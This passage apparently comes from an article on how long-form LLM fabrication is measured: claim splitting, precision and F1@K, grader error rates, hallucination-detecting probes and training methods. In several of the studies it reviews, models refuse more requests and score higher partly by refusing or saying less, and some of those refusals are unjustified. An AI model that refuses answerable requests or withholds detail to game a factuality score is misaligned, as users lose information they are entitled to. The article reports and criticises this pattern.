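The third sentence shows why the rewriting matters. Nobody can check "It won him the Nobel Prize" without knowing what "it" refers to. Once the grader replaces "it" with "special relativity", the evidence contradicts the claim, because the Nobel committee singled out Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. Nine of the ten facts are supported, so the answer's factual precision is 90%.

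The score depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If it kept each date with its event, there would be seven facts and a precision of 86%. If it judged whole sentences, precision would be 75%. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, recommend units smaller than a sentence but larger than the smallest fragments, because a sentence can mix true and false information and the smallest fragments often lack the context needed to check them. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, replaced the splitting step of FActScore, a widely used grader, because that step often produced claims with unresolved pronouns.

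The measured precision also depends on how it is averaged. If one answer contains 10 facts, all true, and another contains 40, half of them true, the average precision per answer is 75%, but only 60% of the facts across both answers are true.

### Precision and coverage

Precision doesn't show how much a model leaves out, so testers also need a measure of coverage. If they have a list of facts that the answer should contain, they can count how many it states correctly. Without such a list, they can compare the number of supported facts, S, with an expected number, K. This is the approach of VeriScore, the grader that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use in *Only Say What You Know*:

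precision P = S ÷ (facts stated)

coverage R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The table applies these formulas to three invented answers from the same model.

| Facts stated | Supported | Precision | Coverage if K = 40 | F1 if K = 40 | F1 if K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 19 | 95% | 48% | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Writing 20 facts instead of 50 raises the model's precision by 15 points with no change in its knowledge. The shorter answer omits nine false facts, but also 21 true ones. The longer answer has the higher F1 if K is 40, and the shorter one does if K is 20, so the choice of K can reverse a ranking. Supported facts beyond K do not increase recall, and a trivial fact counts as much as an important one.

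The scoring rule matters even more when a model refuses to answer, because an answer with no facts has no precision to calculate. The F1 rule gives such an answer a zero, while Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore treats it as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would get the worst possible score under F1 and a perfect score under this version of FActScore.

### How often the graders are wrong

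Zhao and colleagues compared three graders on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact, and their majority verdict was the standard.

| Grader | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.7 minutes |
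| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

Checking 1,000 answers would cost about $21 with FActScore, $67 with BAFE and $493 with SAFE. Checking them one at a time would take about 20 days with SAFE and five with BAFE.

FActScore's low agreement comes mainly from checking facts against a single page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked the fact as unsupported because it was on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. SAFE searches more widely than BAFE, but Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's search results and suspect that the extra text distracts the judge.

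They built BAFE themselves, so an independent test might find a smaller lead. Even BAFE disagreed with the human majority on 84 of the 786 facts, or 11%. That is slightly more than the share of false facts it found in GPT-4o's biographies, so the absolute figures are unreliable. Comparisons between short and long biographies are more reliable if the grader makes similar mistakes at every length.

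Newer graders don't remove the problem. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a grader that has several language-model agents debate the claims and weights them when it calculates F1. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.701 (p = 0.036). Those figures correspond to only about nine data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

### When missing evidence looks like invention

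A grader can reject true facts and accept false ones. If *p* is the true precision, *a* the share of true facts it rejects and *m* the share of false facts it accepts, then

measured precision = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports measured values for both error rates. The researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude, with web search, label the names, dates and other details. Claude caught 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the details that nobody had changed. If a model got 95% of such details right, these error rates would put its measured precision at 81%, and nearly four in five flagged details would be true.

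A tester who has estimated *a* and *m* by hand can reverse the calculation:

p = (measured precision − m) ÷ (1 − a − m)

The correction fails if it uses the same pair of error rates for every subject. Fewer web pages cover obscure people, so a grader is more likely to miss the evidence for a true claim about them. Suppose the grader rejects 3% of true facts about famous people and 15% of those about obscure people, and accepts 20% of false facts about either group. A model that is right 95% of the time about both groups would score 93% on the famous people and 82% on the obscure ones. Models do make more mistakes about rare subjects, but part of any measured gap may come from the grader.

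Researchers also disagree about how to count claims they find no evidence for or against. In the detection study, Claude labeled these as invented, while Becker and colleagues left them out. If a biography has 12 supported claims, three contradicted claims and five without evidence, its precision is 60% if the last five count as invented and 80% if they are left out.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) doesn't count an outdated claim as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training text. For example, a model trained on text up to September 2023 might name Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, which has been false since the 2024 Games in Paris. The benchmark has short questions and long writing tasks, both drawn from Wikipedia, as well as questions about things that don't exist. It generates new questions for each test, which makes memorised answers less of a problem.

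### Do short-form scores predict long-form scores?

Testers could skip most of the work of measuring fabrication in long answers if models that did well on short questions reliably did well in long answers too. I found no published correlation between the two across a broad range of models. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues come closest to reporting one, but most of their 16 models scored too similarly to show how well one format predicts the other.

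A rough correlation between accuracy on SimpleQA and the factual precision of biographies can be calculated from the results in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). It is about 0.75 across 18 combinations of model and training, made up of three open models, each in its original form and after five kinds of fine-tuning. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies for short and long answers, so only the three original models were tested unchanged in both formats. The correlation mostly shows that a good starting model and a good training method tend to help in both.

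In one exception, training Llama 3 8B on answers it had generated itself, instead of on the reference answers, lowered its SimpleQA accuracy from 8.7% to 6.0% but raised the precision of its biographies from 25.0% to 27.5%. Someone choosing between the two training methods by SimpleQA accuracy alone would have picked the one that gave less precise biographies.

The damage from ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts also showed far more clearly in long answers than in short ones. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on four short-form tests fell by about 1.5 points, but the precision of its biographies fell by eight points, and the number of correct claims per biography fell from 29 to 14. The two formats used different training sets, which may explain part of the difference.

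Errors in grading long answers probably weaken the measured relation further, making the two formats look less closely related than they are. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports that most automatic measures of question answering had higher correlations on short answers than on long ones.

### Using short questions to choose what a model learns to write

Becker and colleagues used short questions to edit long training answers. They took 3,468 requests and answers that people had written, and had GPT-5-mini split each answer into claims and write five questions about each claim that required knowledge. Before training, the model, Qwen3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that confirmed it and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims passed. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers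 without the claims that failed, and the researchers trained the model on the result.

They compared this with training on the original answers and with an older filter that keeps claims the model considers highly probable. Each test covered 500 subjects. The false-claim counts in the table are derived from the reported precision.

| Test and training | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Precision |
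|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations, original answers | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| WildHallucinations, probability filter | 0 | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 81.2% |
| WildHallucinations, short-question filter | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |
| Biographies, original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies, probability filter | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Biographies, short-question filter | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

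The short-question filter gave the highest precision, but in the biographies it removed half of the true claims along with more than three quarters of the false ones. The probability filter removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. It looks better for a service whose users want detail, though more than half of the biographical claims it kept were still false.

Becker and colleagues report a FActScore of 76.4% for the biographies after short-question filtering, compared with 34.1% after ordinary training. Most of that rise comes from counting refusals as perfect answers. Without refusals, the score is about 52%. Even that may overstate the method's benefit, because the model presumably refused to write about the people it had learned least about.

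A further experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training data, keeping the requests and the number of refusals constant. Precision in biographies was 51.8% when all the claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. This is good evidence that training on known claims reduces fabrication in long text, and that short questions can identify those claims. But the model's own refusals also rose, from four when no claims were known to 214 when all were, and the remaining answers differed in how many claims they contained. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning when not to write a biography.

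The model also became more likely to refuse unanswerable short prompts. It refused 66% of those about invented concepts, compared with 44% after ordinary training, though a smaller share of its refusals was justified. Becker and colleagues didn't test its accuracy on answerable short questions about stored facts, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy carries over between formats.

### Rewarding both formats

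Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison, because the same trained model can be tested on both short and long answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. A short answer scored 1 point if correct, 0.1 if the model refused and 0 if wrong. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than refusing whenever the model's chance of being right was above 10%. A long answer scored 1 point only if every claim in it was supported, minus small penalties for poor formatting or too little detail.

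The training sharply reduced wrong short answers. On trivia questions, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, the model became much more cautious without learning more of the facts. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested long answers with 100 biography prompts from FActScore and 100 general-topic prompts from LongFact. Precision, the share of claims that were correct, rose in these answers too. Multiplying precision by the average number of claims estimates how many correct claims an answer contained, which helps show why precision rose.

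| Model and test | True claims per answer, before → after | False claims per answer, before → after | Precision, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| Qwen, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 89.9% → 97.3% |
| MiMo, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 19.1% → 27.2% |
| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 84.7% → 91.2% |

Qwen's biographies had more true claims and far fewer false ones. In the other rows, the models lost true claims as well as false ones. The all-or-nothing reward makes that loss likely. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of earning the point, and one with five has a 77% chance. The penalty for too little detail is at most 0.2, so the shorter answer still gets a higher reward on average.

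The trained Qwen refused about 30% of the biography requests, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that caution learned from short questions carried over to long answers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the training included long answers and the long-answer reward also favours saying less. Testing the conclusion would require a model trained only on short questions. The answer-level score for Qwen's biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but it counts refusals as correct. If about 30 of those 44 points came from refusals, only around 14 in every 100 requests produced a biography without errors.

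Another of their experiments suggests that learned caution can be quite narrow. They put an instruction to admit ignorance in half of the training prompts and removed it from all the test prompts. The model then refused none of the unanswerable questions. Since caution can disappear when the instruction changes, testers shouldn't assume that it carries over from short questions to long answers.

### Catching an invention as the model writes it

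Claim-by-claim grading takes place after an answer is finished, when a user may already have read it. A detector inside the model can flag a suspicious name or date immediately. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes a probe that reads the network's internal values at each token, *hᵢ*, and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here *w* and *b* are learned parameters, and σ converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in just the last digits.

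On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, which rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the network. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.71. Both methods did better on short answers, where the best detector had an AUC of 0.98 and semantic entropy had 0.81.

Even the best detector isn't reliable enough to correct text without supervision. At a setting that flagged 10% of the true details, it caught about 72% of the invented ones in long answers. In an answer with 100 details, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven invented details and nine true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

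Detectors trained on short answers do worse on long text, but those trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the short-answer detectors on short text. Long answers are therefore the better choice for developers who can build only one training set. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so they seem to detect something that isn't specific to one model.

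The main errors the detector misses are false relations between real things. In the Einstein example, special relativity and the Nobel Prize both exist, so neither name is invented. Checking whole claims would cover such errors, but a system usually can't extract a claim until the sentence ends. For this reason, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the focus on names and other entities. It replaces the simple probe with a small neural network that can detect more complex patterns.

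Stopping a model from giving a wrong answer is harder than flagging the error. On SimpleQA, the detection study replaced an answer with a refusal as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Wrong answers became less common, but reducing them substantially also removed about half of the correct ones. Long answers allow other interventions, such as deleting one sentence and continuing, but the study didn't test them.

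### Writing only the reliable part

Luo and colleagues try to prevent fabrication with calibration-aware generation, a method that separates a model's reasoning from its answer. They train a model to reason through possible content in steps, label each step as reliable or unreliable, and then base its answer on the reliable steps.

To create training examples, the researchers had a model reason and answer as usual. They split each reasoning step into claims, checked the claims with a search engine, and calculated the share that the evidence supported. They labeled a step "reliable" if this share was above a threshold. GPT-5 then revised the answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learned from these examples to produce both the labels and the revised answer, so it doesn't need a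 search engine when a user asks a question.

For smaller models, Luo and colleagues added a second stage in which the model writes its own text and a larger trained model supplies better token probabilities at each step. This stage should also reduce exposure bias.

The first stage raised average F1 across five long-form tests from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3 14B. Qwen3 8B's average rose from 65.6 to 69.1, then to 70.6 after the second stage. On biographies, Llama's score rose from 48.2 to 61.1 with the full method and to 55.7 without the labels, so more than half of the gain came from the rest of the training.

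The Qwen models' answers also became 56–63% shorter, although their reasoning shrank by at most 13%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the answers remained informative, but F1 is a weak test of this because its coverage score stops rising once an answer has K supported facts. If K is 15, an answer can drop from 30 supported facts to 15 without lowering that score. The number of true claims per answer would show how much detail users lose.

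When reliable documents are available, they help much more than training. Retrieved evidence raised the untrained Qwen3 8B's biography score from 39.9 to 84.4, while the first stage of training without evidence raised it to 49.7. Combining evidence with both stages of training gave 88.2.

Huang and colleagues' method works on individual tokens. During fine-tuning, if the model gives a wrong token a higher probability than the correct one, part of the training target moves to a special "reject" token. When the model generates text, the program keeps several possible continuations and penalises those in which "reject" has a high probability, but never outputs the token itself. With this method, Llama 3 8B's biographies had a precision of 29.8%, compared with 25.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and contained more correct claims. The original model scored 33.1%, so the method recovered only part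 of the precision lost in fine-tuning.

Even when a model is given all the reliable facts it needs, its long answer can contain fabrication. He, Yen and colleagues put a list of claims in the prompt and asked models to use all of them and add nothing. No model managed this in more than 30% of its answers. Some failures were omissions, but in tasks that allowed omissions, every model still added at least one unsupported claim in 30% or more of its answers. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

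### Which format to use

Short questions are the best way to map which facts a model has stored. A report on such a test should give the exact prompts, the number of samples, the temperature, and the rule for calling a fact "known". It should also explain how the testers selected the questions, how they treated refusals, and whether the model could reason or search before answering.

To measure how writing at length affects recall, testers should ask for the same facts in short questions and in a long answer. They should report the wording of both prompts and how many facts were right in both, wrong in both, right only in the short answer, and right only in the long one. They should count omissions separately, and also report how often two wordings of the same short question get different answers. The margin of error should account for several facts coming from the same long answer.

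Estimating how much fabrication users will see requires testing free-form long answers. The test requests should resemble real ones in subject and length, so a medical service should use medical questions rather than requests for biographies. Alongside precision, evaluators should report the number of true and false claims per answer, the number of refusals, and the value of K if they use F1@K. They should also explain how the grader split the text into claims, where it looked for evidence, and how it treated claims for which it found none.

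Testers should check a random sample of the grader's verdicts by hand, separately for common and rare subjects, and report how often the grader rejected true claims and accepted false ones. If the grader rejects about 10% of true claims, checking 200 true claims measures that rate to within about four percentage points.
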